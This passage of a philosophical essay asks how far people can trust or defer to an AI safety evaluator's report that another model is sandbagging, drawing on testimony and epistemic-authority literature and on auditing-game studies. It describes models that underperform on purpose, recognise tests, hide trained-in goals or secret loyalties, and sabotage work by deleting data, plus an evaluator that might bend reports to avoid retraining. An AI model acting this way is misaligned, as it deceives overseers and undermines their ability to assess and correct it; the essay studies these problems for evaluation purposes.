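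The responsibility requirement also handles some cases awkwardly. A four-year-old who says that the kitchen is on fire is hardly responsible for the claim, but any sensible adult would go and look. Defenders of the first premise can reply that the child's words are evidence without being full testimony. Hinchman's view allows this, since he accepts that a speaker can also give people reasons by adding to their evidence. But then the argument, even if it succeeds, shows only that A's report comes without A's guarantee, not that the report is worthless.

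On the second premise, Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that these systems mimic human reasoning without understanding the language they produce, so they can neither believe nor disbelieve what they output. That makes them more like thermometers than liars. Bernard Williams reached a similar conclusion in 1973. A person can assert what she doesn't believe without malfunctioning, but Williams thought that a machine whose output departs from the inner state that normally produces it has merely broken down.

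Sandbagging is difficult to fit into Williams's scheme. A model that researchers have trained to fail a test it could pass is working as they intended, so its low score is not a breakdown. Billy Wheeler proposes that a machine can be a testifier if it can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation. Iizuka doubted that publicly available chatbots such as ChatGPT could do this. The sandbagging models in the auditing games seem able to, at least in their outward behaviour. Philosophers have not settled whether there is any belief behind that behaviour.

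The claim that AI systems are not accountable for what they report is better supported. A developer can retrain or retire an evaluator that makes mistakes, but this is more like recalibrating a thermometer than disgracing a witness. If an evaluator did adjust its reports to avoid being retrained, that would offer little reassurance, because the evaluator would have a reason to please its developer whether or not the reports were true.

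### New names for what an AI produces

If A's report isn't testimony, it isn't much like a dial reading either. Sanford Goldberg defines an instrument-based belief as one a person forms by relying on an instrument's output or "read-out". Freiman complains that philosophers writing about such beliefs concentrate on signals and mechanisms. They would ask whether the green light on a phone charger is reliable, but pay little attention to the statement "the battery is full".

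Goldberg (2012), in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, defends a deeper difference between testimony and instrument readings. He thinks that when someone believes a speaker, the process that produced the belief includes the speaker's own thinking. Gerken, in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, explains that judging how reliably a hearer formed her belief therefore involves judging how the speaker arrived at the statement. Goldberg does not extend this to a clock, whose workings are not part of anyone's thinking. A doesn't fit easily into either category. It may have no thoughts, but it selects and weighs passages from thousands of pages, which is where a human investigator would do her thinking and make her mistakes.

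Several philosophers have responded with new categories. Freiman and Boaz Miller introduced "quasi-testimony", which Álvarez and Espinosa describe as statements by non-human sources that resemble testimony but lack some of its essential features, such as the speaker's exposure to moral and social sanctions. Álvarez and Espinosa reject the term because they think testimony makes sense only among people bound by social norms. Freiman later proposed "technology-based belief", for which the source is not human but the content is in ordinary language. He has since added "AI-testimony". To qualify, an output must state or imply a proposition, be generated and delivered by an AI with no other human directly involved, and strike the hearer much as a person's testimony would.

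Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that such definitions are little help in deciding when to rely on an AI. They can also exclude cases that should count. Bell imagines a student who gets essays from several chatbots and hands in the best one. The professor learns something from it, but it may not qualify as AI-testimony because a person selected it. Much of what GPT-5.6 Sol found about the Hugging Face attack might not qualify for the same reason, since Wijk and colleagues chose what to pass on. Iizuka similarly complains that nobody has worked out when a technology-based belief is justified.

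Bell would rather treat an AI as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one, and see which lessons carry over. He adapts Mary Hesse's account of analogy in science. A lesson about human witnesses applies to an AI if the two share the features on which the lesson depends and no known difference undermines the comparison. Someone choosing between two human experts would look at their records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them, and Bell thinks the same considerations apply to choosing between two AI systems. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, goes further and defends AI testimony outright with what he calls a "deceptive argument". He believes this argument makes quasi-testimony unnecessary.

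Bell's approach is the most useful of these for someone making a decision because it directs attention to particular similarities and differences, but whether it works depends on the case.

### A thermometer, a chess engine and a biased evaluator

If a thermometer reads 26°C, a user who believes the temperature is exactly 26°C will usually be wrong, because no thermometer is perfectly accurate. Iizuka holds that the user really believes it is "about 26 degrees", so the user is interpreting the reading instead of taking it at face value. Iizuka suggests classifying beliefs by how the hearer treats the output. Someone who reads "B can break into a network" and simply believes it is treating A as a testifier. Someone who thinks "A also raises this alarm for a third of harmless models" is treating A as an instrument. People can also treat human speakers as instruments, such as a friend who always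 exaggerates.

A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions, typically giving a number for how far one side is ahead. Its output is closer to an expert's judgement than to a measurement, and nobody could follow all the calculations behind it. But players can check its reliability without thinking it sincere, by playing on from many positions and seeing how often the side it favoured wins. If the engine printed "White is winning" instead of a number, they would have just as much reason to believe it. Freiman distinguishes technology-based beliefs from instrument-based ones by the use of ordinary language, but the chess example suggests that this matters little to whether a belief is justified. It matters more to how people react, because they are tempted to treat a program that writes fluent sentences as a person.

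A does a wider range of things than the chess engine. Magnus imagines a language model that has learned chess from both games and conversations about chess. It might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. He blames this on chatbots having a map of what people say but no connection to the world. That is a poor description of evaluators that run commands and question other models. His better point is that a chatbot's reliability varies with the topic and the wording of the request, and that its developer may alter it between uses. So A's record is informative only about the version that testers examined, when it is used with similar instructions and targets.

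Suppose A's developer, perhaps unintentionally, rewarded A during training for judging the developer's own models safe. If A had the same bias about every model it assessed, it would resemble a thermometer that always reads two degrees low. Tests on models with known faults would reveal the bias, and readers could allow for it. But if A favoured only its developer's newest model, tests on other models would not reveal the bias.

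People would ask who was paying a human witness. Bell lists bias among the features that AI systems share with people, but the AI counterpart he gives is data that developers wrongly left out of training. A reward for giving one particular answer is more like a bribe. The equivalent question about A is who trained it and what they rewarded, and answering it doesn't require deciding whether A is lying. Bell lists the later stages of an AI's training among the differences, and thinks they have no human counterpart. That training could determine what A reports, so by his own rule he would have to set aside the analogy with a testifier.

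### When the instrument can recognise a test

A thermometer could be accurate in the laboratory where engineers calibrate it and read two degrees low everywhere else. It would pass every calibration but fail Sosa's first condition, because it would not be reliable where people use it. Calibration is good evidence about ordinary thermometers only because everyone has reason to think that mercury expands the same way in a laboratory and a kitchen.

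Nobody has an equally good reason to think that A behaves the same way on test cases as it does on B. Claude 4.6 repeatedly remarked that it was being tested when it was the model under evaluation. But developers also use the same models as evaluators, and a model that can recognise a test of its own behaviour can probably recognise some tests of its judgement. It might not answer differently when it recognises a test, but a good score wouldn't show whether it did.

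Pritchard distinguishes reliability from safety. He describes a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw, so that it nearly fails whenever anyone pulls the cord. It is reliable because its success rate is high, but it isn't safe, because it could easily have failed on any of those occasions. Pritchard argues that generative AI is an unsafe source in this sense, and that we therefore can't gain knowledge by trusting it. The people deciding about B have to act on probabilities, so they may not need knowledge, but they do need to find out what kind of errors A makes. If A judges 990 of 1,000 known cases correctly and its ten mistakes are scattered at random, the score is a fair guide to how it will do on B. If A goes wrong whenever a real release is at stake, and no release is at stake in the tests, it could score 1,000 out of 1,000 and still be wrong about B.

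So calibration is enough for the thermometer and the chess engine, but with A, testers also need some reason to think it treats test cases and real ones alike. They might get this evidence by hiding known cases among real ones, provided A couldn't tell them apart, or by examining how the developer trained A. This consistency is part of what people want from an honest witness, whose account should depend on what happened and not on who is asking or what they will do with the answer. A machine can have or lack this property whether or not it has beliefs.

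### Warrant, blame and truth

For practical purposes, A's report is best treated as an instrument reading, with that extra check. The people deciding about B should ask for A's record on similar cases and for evidence that the record applies to this one. They shouldn't give A the default trust that an anti-reductionist would give a stranger, or take its confident wording as an assurance.

The classification also rules out blaming A for a false report. Goldberg says that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the way they used the computer, but not the computer itself. For A's report, those who might be blamed include the developer who trained A, the team that wrote its instructions and whoever chose which findings to publish. Freiman, borrowing a phrase from Helen Nissenbaum, calls this the problem of "many hands": when many people contribute to a result,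 it may not be clear who should answer for it. Nobody has guaranteed the report until somebody adopts it as their own, and publishing it isn't enough. When Anthropic printed Mythos Preview's opinion of its assessment, it vouched that the model had produced that opinion. It also called the review broadly reasonable, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that the review was right.

Whether A's report counts as testimony doesn't determine whether it is true. Fricker accepts that a traveller who discovers that the station announcer is a machine keeps her reason to believe the train times. Lackey describes a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution well without believing it. Pritchard thinks she betrays her pupils' trust, but he agrees that they can and should rely on what she tells them. Similarly, A's warning about B could be correct even if A has no beliefs and nobody vouches for the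 warning. An honest human expert who read the same transcripts could have missed what A found.

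## How far to defer to a source that knows more

If A knows more about B than the people deciding whether to release B, perhaps they should believe A and set their own opinions aside. Deference is believing something because a better-placed source says it, without checking it. People often defer to doctors and physicists, but philosophers disagree about whether people who defer should still give any weight to their own reasons.

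### What makes a source an authority

Philosophers call a source worth deferring to an epistemic authority. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, offers several definitions, and the fullest has three parts. A source is an epistemic authority for a person if:

- she believes that it is able and prepared to help her reach an epistemic goal, such as knowledge;
- it has this ability because it is in a substantially better position than she is to reach that goal;
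- her belief about it is true.

How far to defer to a source depends on the subject and can change over time. A virologist has no special authority on plumbing, and a doctor who was once good may no longer be.

The word "substantially" excludes small advantages. If one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, the first isn't normally an authority for the second. Knowing more is also not enough. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to use much of what GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about the Hugging Face attack, so whatever Sol knew about the unused parts did not help them. If A were holding back effort on safety work, it would fail the definition in a different way, because it would be able to help but not prepared to.

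Being an expert is different from being an authority in Jäger's sense. According to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people do, and a very substantial number of true ones. A grandmother can be her grandchild's authority on how fish breathe without knowing much about fish. An expert who can't or won't explain anything to laypeople is not an authority for them.

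Authority over belief also differs from the power to give orders, although the two often go together. The head of a fire department can order people out of a building, and probably got the job by knowing about fires. Popularity is easier to mistake for authority. In *Epistemic authority in the digital public sphere*, Bartsch, Neuberger and colleagues require an authority to have both a perceived and an actual advantage in knowledge, and a source can become popular with only the perceived one. If every developer used A as its evaluator, the reason could be that they trust A or that A is cheap, so its wide use would not show that A knows more.

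### Replacing one's own reasons

The strictest view of deference comes from political philosophy. Joseph Raz held that a legitimate authority gives people "preemptive" reasons, which replace their own. When two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, she considers the arguments on both sides and decides. If they then weighed those arguments again themselves, there would have been no point in asking her.

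Linda Zagzebski applied this to belief in 2012. Her preemption thesis is that an authority's belief is a reason for me to believe the same thing, and that it replaces my other relevant reasons rather than adding to them. I can still think about my old reasons, but my belief should no longer rest on them. I should treat someone as an authority when I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing her than by working it out myself.

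The main argument for preemption, which Zagzebski took from Raz, concerns track records. Suppose A judges whether models are sandbagging and is right about 90 of every 100. A reader who looks at the same models is right about 60, and her mistakes have nothing to do with A's. Their results would look like this:

| | A right | A wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reader right | 54 | 6 |
| Reader wrong | 36 | 4 |

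They disagree about 42 models, and A is right about 36 of them. If the reader always follows A, she will be right 90 times. Suppose she instead follows her own opinion in a third of the disagreements, without knowing which ones to pick. She can expect to correct two of A's mistakes and add twelve of her own, and so to be right only 80 times. Raz concluded that she can match the authority's accuracy only by replacing her judgement completely with its own.

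The example works only if the reader can't tell when A is wrong. Suppose she overrules A about five models, because in each case she has found an important file that A never opened, and she is right about four of them. Then she will be right 93 times, more often than A. Overruling A improves her results whenever she is right in more than half of the cases she picks, even if she is much less accurate than A overall.

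Her opinion is also informative in the cases where she should follow A. A is right 54 times out of 58 (93%) when they agree, and 36 times out of 42 (86%) when they disagree. If she ignored her own opinion, she would be 90% confident in every case, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree.

A preemptionist can reply that the example is unrealistic because it makes the reader's mistakes independent of A's. Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that an expert has usually considered everything a layperson knows and reasoned about it better. Everyday experience suggests to a pupil that two events either happen at the same time or don't. When she learns that Einstein denied this, she shouldn't weigh her experience against his theory, because he had the same experience and took it into account. If she moves away from his view, she is probably counting some evidence twice,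 using evidence he knows to be irrelevant, or weighing evidence badly. If A had fully considered the reader's evidence, it would be right as often when the reader disagreed with it as when she agreed.

Grundmann limits his argument to cases in which the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside his field, or that the same evidence could rationally support different answers. He thinks most encounters between laypeople and experts are like this.

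He also explains how a reason can stop counting without disappearing. Fred sees some widgets that look red, and a trustworthy colleague tells him that a red lamp is shining on them. The widgets still look red, but their appearance no longer supports the belief that they are red, and looking again won't help. Constantin and Grundmann, in their own *Epistemic Authority*, say that an authority's belief affects a layperson's evidence in the same way. Once she learns that someone better at evaluating her evidence has already done so, she should stop relying on it directly.

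### What the critics say

Some critics of preemption think it is never right. Others, including Jäger and Katherine Dormandy, allow it in some cases, such as when a person is completely clueless and knows that the authority is highly reliable.

Jäger points out that authorities don't know everything. When the philosopher Joseph Bocheński was training as a pilot, he carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet along a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him, but may have had good reasons for his own plan that the instructor hadn't considered.

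Constantin and Grundmann reply that if a layperson can answer a question with a method at least as good as the expert's, the expert no longer has authority on that question. An astronomer may predict that a comet will be visible tonight, but anyone with good eyesight can go outside and see whether it is. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose her authority even if people saw the comet exactly when she predicted. That would be a strange result, but both sides agree that the layperson should believe what she sees.

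In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Jäger criticises preemption as a "Hobbesian approach" that goes especially wrong when the layperson and the authority already agree. Even then, preemption would require the layperson to stop relying on her own reasons. Dormandy argues that the authority's word and an independent reason together support a claim better than the authority's word alone. Preemptionists answer that this risks counting a reason twice, because the authority may have relied on it too. Dormandy has the stronger argument when the reasons are independent, as in the table. If the reader had only skimmed the transcripts that A analysed, her agreement would add much less.

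Jennifer Lackey is more worried about bad authorities. Someone who grows up among white supremacists will probably choose authorities who share their beliefs, and preemption would then require him to set aside the reasons he might have used to doubt them. Jäger replies that these people aren't authorities under his definition, since they don't know more. He admits that this defends the definition but doesn't help someone who has picked the wrong authority. The people deciding about B have the same problem. According to the track-record argument, they should follow A if A is better than they are, but they may not know whether it is.

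Lackey also argues that preemption leaves a person unable to reject obviously absurd advice. In Zagzebski's example, a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. Zagzebski says the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann doesn't think she can give this answer, because if the patient's medical reasons count for nothing, he can't use them to dismiss the doctor, just as Fred can't dismiss his colleague by pointing out how red the widgets look. The patient may use only reasons from outside medicine, such as a logical mistake by the doctor, disagreement among doctors, or the physical impossibility of swallowing so many pills.

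Grundmann accepts that preemption will sometimes require people to believe things that seem absurd to them, and he thinks they are often right to do so. For example, a beginner in logic who is certain that an argument is invalid should still believe an instructor who tells him it is valid. But Grundmann concedes that preemption may be only partial when the evidence of someone's expertise is weak. The people deciding about B have only weak evidence of A's expertise unless they have a good record of A's performance on similar cases.

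Arnon Keren defends preemption on different grounds. He holds that trusting a speaker means lowering one's guard, and that someone who keeps her own reasons in reserve is still guarding against a false belief. Jäger replies that a person can trust a speaker to some degree without dropping her guard completely, and that it may not be rational to trust that speaker in the first place. Keren's argument is even weaker for A, because it concerns what a hearer does when she accepts a speaker's invitation to trust. An AI's report is better treated as an instrument reading, and checking a reading against other evidence is not a breach of trust.

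The critics also think preemption neglects understanding. A good teacher wants pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong, not just copy the answer. Likewise, if the people deciding simply adopt A's conclusion, they can delay B's release, but to fix B they need to know what A found and why it points to sandbagging.

### Artificial authorities

Rico Hauswald argues for a concept of epistemic authority that could include AI systems. As Bell explains, Hauswald starts from cases in which people already defer to things that have no beliefs or don't give testimony. If deference makes sense there, an authority doesn't need to have a mind. A definition based on being better placed to provide knowledge, like Jäger's, needs little change to cover authorities without minds, although it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to be "prepared" to help.

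Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that large language models cannot be epistemic authorities because they cannot take responsibility or be accountable. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" Hauswald has a point about the track-record argument, because the 90 correct answers in the example are just as correct if nobody can hold A responsible for the other ten.

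In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini deny that an AI system can be a genuine expert or that its high accuracy obliges people to rely on its predictions. They allow it at most a weak form of authority in certain contexts.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but rejects preemption for them. He thinks the usual objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI. People may assume that such an accurate system has already considered their reasons. It shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them of a mistake, and it may give a verdict without any reasons to replace the ones they gave up.

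This describes a program that classifies X-rays better than it describes A, which can write pages of reasons and express doubt about any of them. That doubt is useful only if A expresses it where it is likely to be wrong. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) requires a system to indicate when its output is uncertain, beyond its reliable scope or in need of checking. If A did this accurately, people could often tell when it was likely to be wrong, and the track-record argument for preemption would lose the assumption it depends on. Greenblatt found that Sol's analysis was often overconfident, so Sol did not indicate its uncertainty accurately.

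Lange's alternative belongs to a family of "total evidence" views, whose other defenders he lists as Dougherty, Lackey, Jäger and Dormandy. On these views, an authority's judgement carries a lot of weight but goes into the balance with everything else a person knows. For AI, Lange adds a rule for when to defer. A user should withhold or reconsider deference if any of the following is true:

1. The claim is outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
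2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she should defer. Lange argues that this gives people an epistemic reason, as well as a moral one, to keep humans in control, because someone has to notice when one of the conditions applies. Keeping humans in control should also keep human experts in practice.

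### Should people defer to A about B?

In one respect, preemption suits A's report unusually well. A's claim that B scored low on purpose is like the colleague's remark about the red lamp. If the people deciding accept it, the low scores stop being evidence that B is harmless, and more low scores on the same tests wouldn't change that. They can't reasonably dismiss A's report by citing the scores. But if A is wrong, they have discarded real evidence that B is weak, and repeating the tests won't reveal the mistake.

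Someone who prefers a total evidence view can agree that the scores are worth little here, but is more likely to disagree about other evidence. Suppose the people also know that B's developer removed almost all hacking material from B's training data. On Zagzebski's original thesis, they should set this aside once they recognise A as an authority. Grundmann and Lange would both have them ask whether A knew about it. If A did, Grundmann would give it no further weight. Lange would in principle let them keep weighing it, but his rule then tells them to defer, so in practice the two views seem to give nearly the same advice.

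It is harder to tell whether Lange's conditions ever allow deferring to a danger claim. Testers can validate A on models trained to sandbag, because they know the right answers for those models. But as far as anyone knows, nobody trained B to sandbag, and if it does sandbag, it may do so differently. This problem is common, because most of the important danger claims concern new models. B falls within A's domain if we describe that domain as detecting sandbagging in language models, but not if we describe it as detecting sandbagging in models that researchers have deliberately altered. Lange's rule doesn't settle which description to use.

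Evidence of bias or recurring errors is also easy to find in evaluators that people have studied closely, such as Sol, which habitually adopts other agents' points of view. An evaluator that nobody had studied would have no such evidence against it, but it wouldn't qualify as an authority because its reliability wouldn't have been demonstrated.

Disagreement between AI evaluators is easy to produce. A developer that disliked A's warning about B could run other models on the same transcripts, or vary the instructions, until one of them cleared B. Lange requires the dissenting authority to be comparably reliable, but this helps only if people know how reliable both evaluators are. Otherwise, a developer that wants to release B can always find a reason not to defer to A.

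The people deciding will also often know something that A didn't consider, because A can read only what people give it. The transcripts that OpenAI first supplied about the Hugging Face attack left out most of the relevant activity, so even a perfect reader would have missed it. This condition is the easiest to deal with. As Lange suggests, people can give the system the missing information and ask it to reassess, which is much quicker with A than with a committee of professors.

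So A's claim that B is deliberately scoring low could meet all four conditions, in which case Lange's rule would not permit simple deference. He accepts that few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities, though he thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close. He did not design the rule specifically for safety evaluators, and they seem to fit it poorly.

The rule is more useful if people apply it to each part of a report separately. Sol has a good, easily checked record of identifying which agent wrote a message, so it would be reasonable to defer to Sol on that question unless something suggested a mistake. It has no such record of judging whether an agent meant to deceive. People can therefore defer mostly on questions they could have answered themselves with enough time. That still saves a great deal of work, but it gives them much less help with the judgement for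 which they most needed A.

On a total evidence view, A's report is a reason to think B dangerous, and possibly a strong one, even if the people deciding don't defer to A. They could postpone the release for a few weeks while a security expert tests B. For that, they need only think that A might be right.

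## How a non-expert can tell whether an evaluator is reliable

Suppose B's developer runs its own evaluator, C, on the same test records, and C reports that B isn't hiding anything and is just bad at hacking. The people deciding about B now have two reports that can't both be right, and they can't tell which to believe by analysing the records themselves. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) calls this the novice/2-expert problem. A novice in this sense has no opinions about the subject, or doesn't trust the ones he has, and must decide before he could become an expert.

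Goldman thinks a layperson's reliance on experts needn't be blind, as Hardwig had called it. A juror who didn't see the crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good her eyesight is. Similarly, a novice can look at rival experts' arguments, interests, biases, and track records, at how many other experts agree with each, and at what "meta-experts" (people who know who the experts are) think of them.

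### Arguments, numbers, credentials and interests

An expert's argument usually depends on statements that only another expert could check, so Goldman doesn't expect it to convince a novice directly. But the novice can watch the experts debate. If one answers every objection and her rival answers none, she probably knows more. Goldman is cautious about this evidence because a well-coached witness can also sound well informed. The evidence is even weaker with AI evaluators, because a language model can produce a fluent reply to any objection within seconds, for whichever side its instructions assign it. In a long argument between A and C about B, the one with the larger budget might get the last word. In the Hugging Face investigation, an analysis agent readily produced a defence of a misleading write-up.

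Counting how many experts agree can also mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and argues that a novice who knows this should give their agreement no extra weight. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. On Goldman's view, a second opinion adds something only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when she is wrong. The developer could run fifty copies of C and get fifty all-clears, but a fault that misled one copy would probably mislead the rest.

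Goldman treats degrees and professional accreditation as appraisals by meta-experts, because they show that established experts found someone competent. An AI evaluator has no degree, but people who study evaluators could vouch for A. The people deciding about B should then ask how the appraisers know A is good. If the appraisers read A's reports and found them impressive, they have judged its arguments, though with more skill than a novice could. If they gave A cases with known answers, their appraisal summarizes its track record.

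Interests are easier for a novice to assess. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can use that comparison without understanding oncology, although part of the gap may have arisen because companies paid for research on drugs that already looked promising. C belongs to a company that wants to release B, which is a reason to doubt its all-clear. If A came from a competitor, that would be a reason to doubt its alarm. An alarm from C would be more convincing than either report, because it would go against the interests of C's owner. But an evaluator with no motive to mislead may still be unable to detect sandbagging.

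### Track records

Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence. Goldman argues that novices can sometimes check an expert's past answers even if they couldn't judge them when she gave them. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, a novice can infer that she has some special way of knowing, even if he has no idea what it is.

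An evaluator's record is better evidence of reliability if the questions have many possible answers. A doctor who picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands has probably not guessed. "Is B dangerous?" is a yes-or-no question, which an evaluator could often answer correctly by luck. A correct report of exactly what B does, and in which circumstances, is much less likely to be a lucky guess.

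Claims about past incidents and about abilities can become checkable in the way Goldman requires, once someone opens the log or gets the model to do what the evaluator said it could. An evaluator could build a respectable track record on such claims, but would find this much harder with claims about tendencies or safeguards.

### Why danger claims seldom leave a track record

Disasters are rare, which makes it hard to judge evaluators by their track records. Suppose that one new model in 100 would cause a disaster if released. An evaluator that cleared every model without examining it would have a 74% chance of being right about 30 models in a row. Its record would then be the same as that of an excellent evaluator that had examined the same 30 models.

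A tendency may also never show. B might sabotage its developer's work only if it could do so unobserved, and it might not get that chance for years. Its good behaviour in the meantime wouldn't refute A's claim. Anyone can check an astronomer's eclipse prediction on the predicted date, but there is no date by which a claim about what B would do in the right circumstances must prove true or false.

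Worse, people who heed a warning lose the chance to test it. If the developer believes A's warning and keeps B off the market, B does no harm, but it would also have done none if A were wrong. If the developer retrains B to remove the fault, the model it releases is no longer the one A warned about. Doctors have a similar problem, because a patient who recovers after taking a medicine might have recovered anyway. But doctors can compare many treated patients with many untreated ones, while the developer makes only one decision about whether to release B.

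An evaluator's track record is better evidence about its all-clears than about its alarms. When a developer releases a model after an all-clear, the model may cause harm, which would show that the evaluator missed something. An alarm is tested this way only when people ignore it, and they are most likely to ignore the least convincing alarms. If people heeded every alarm, an evaluator that raised one about every model would never have a mistake on its record. Developers would soon tire of it and stop using it, but no one would have shown that it was wrong.

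A developer can reduce the problem by holding B back and continuing to test it in isolation. But further testing does little to settle whether B deliberately scores low on tests, because B would still be being tested.

### Planting faults on purpose

Researchers have started to test auditors by training a particular fault into a model and seeing whether an auditor who doesn't know what the fault is can find it. They call the altered model a "model organism", by analogy with the animals that biologists breed for experiments, and the exercise an auditing game. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues proposed such games as a way to find out whether audits work. They trained a model to have a goal of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, and to conceal that goal. Four teams of people then tried to discover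 it.

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors to produce good statistics, but an AI auditor can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three such agents. One played the game that Marks and colleagues had set for people. Another wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher named, and in 88% of runs its tests could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The third looked for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to review.

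Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of this exercise in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They also used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, which gave them 56 test models. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

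All 56 of these models had a planted fault, but two other games also included harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, AISI and its partners gave a team of three or four people five models, some of which underperformed on purpose unless the prompt contained a password. The harmless models had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data. They ran a light version of Anthropic's usual audit on these and two harmless versions. An AI agent produced about 2,100 transcripts and a report on each model, and a researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

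| Game | Test models | Auditor | Faults found | Harmless models accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 1 faulty | 4 human teams | by 3 teams | no harmless models |
| Anthropic, same game | 1 faulty | AI agent | in 13% of runs, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings | no harmless models |
| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, first phase | 2 faulty, 3 harmless | 1 human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
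| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 faulty | AI agent | in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, 58% with the best tool | no harmless models |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 faulty, 2 harmless | 1 person with an AI agent | 3 of 3 (the agent alone: 1 of 3) | 0 of 2 |

### Misses and false accusations

People did better than AI on the game that Marks and colleagues designed, but four teams are too few to show by how much. The AI's results may also overstate its ability, because Anthropic used the same game to develop and test the agent. In the saboteur game, the agent failed in a way that matters to anyone who reads only the final report. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost these findings when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed less serious misbehaviour, into a summary and average scores. The researcher caught the other two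 saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Success in the AuditBench experiments is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because an evaluator allowed ten guesses can get nine wrong and still succeed. If A had sent the people deciding about B a list of ten possible faults, they would hardly know what to do with it. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses a stricter rule for success in finding hidden preferences. It runs 30 sessions per model and counts a session as a success only if the final report names the exact preference, such as owls or Fanta.

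A game without harmless models can't measure false accusations, and an auditor that suspects every model scores well in it. That is a serious gap for people who have just received an alarm. The sandbagging game does include harmless models, and its results are discouraging. In the first phase, the team worked for up to 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly. Clearing all five without looking would have got three right. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team got two right. Its methods had mostly worked in an easier practice game, but they missed a sandbagger there too.

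Treutlein and colleagues got a much better result, but their test included only two harmless models. An auditor who wrongly accuses half of all harmless models would still clear both one time in four. The sandbagging results come from one team and, across the two games, ten models, which AISI says is too few to estimate a rate.

Researchers can get more data by scoring single answers instead of whole models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested ways to detect when eight models with hidden goals were lying about those goals. When the detectors were allowed to flag at most 2% of honest answers, the best method caught a median of 43% of the lies. It used an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe what is going on inside another model. A baseline that used the test models' own self-reports caught 39%, so looking inside the models added little. The methods were generally good at ranking lies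 above honest answers, which shows that a detector can do very well on that measure and still miss most lies when false accusations have to be rare.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Suppose A had an excellent record on planted faults. Someone who relies on that record to judge its report about B is reasoning roughly like this:

1. A found most of the planted faults and seldom accused harmless models.
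2. The researchers had the right answers: the faulty models had the planted faults, and the harmless ones were harmless.
3. A examined B in the same way as it examined the test models.
4. If B has a fault, it is about as easy to find as the planted ones.
5. So A's verdict on B is about as reliable as its verdicts on the test models.

An evaluator can seem to satisfy the first premise just because researchers have run it many times. Sixteen runs on each of 56 models make almost 900 runs, but they cover only 14 behaviours. If A can't recognise one of those behaviours, more runs won't make up for the test's lack of variety.

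The second premise is usually close to true, though not always. Training sometimes fails to plant a fault clearly. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened smaller versions of the AuditBench models for how clearly they showed the planted behaviour, and ended up testing seven. The harmless models may not be entirely harmless either. One of those in the saboteur game gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. An auditor who flagged it would have lost marks despite having a good reason to flag it. Researchers can mostly deal with this by examining the test models carefully before the game starts.

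#### Does the evaluator behave the same way?

AuditBench's instructions tell the auditor that there is a planted behaviour to find. *Distill to Detect* tells its auditors that the model may have a hidden preference, though not what for. Nobody can give A this kind of hint about B. A proofreader who knows that a page contains a mistake will read it more carefully than usual and be more reluctant to report that it is fine.

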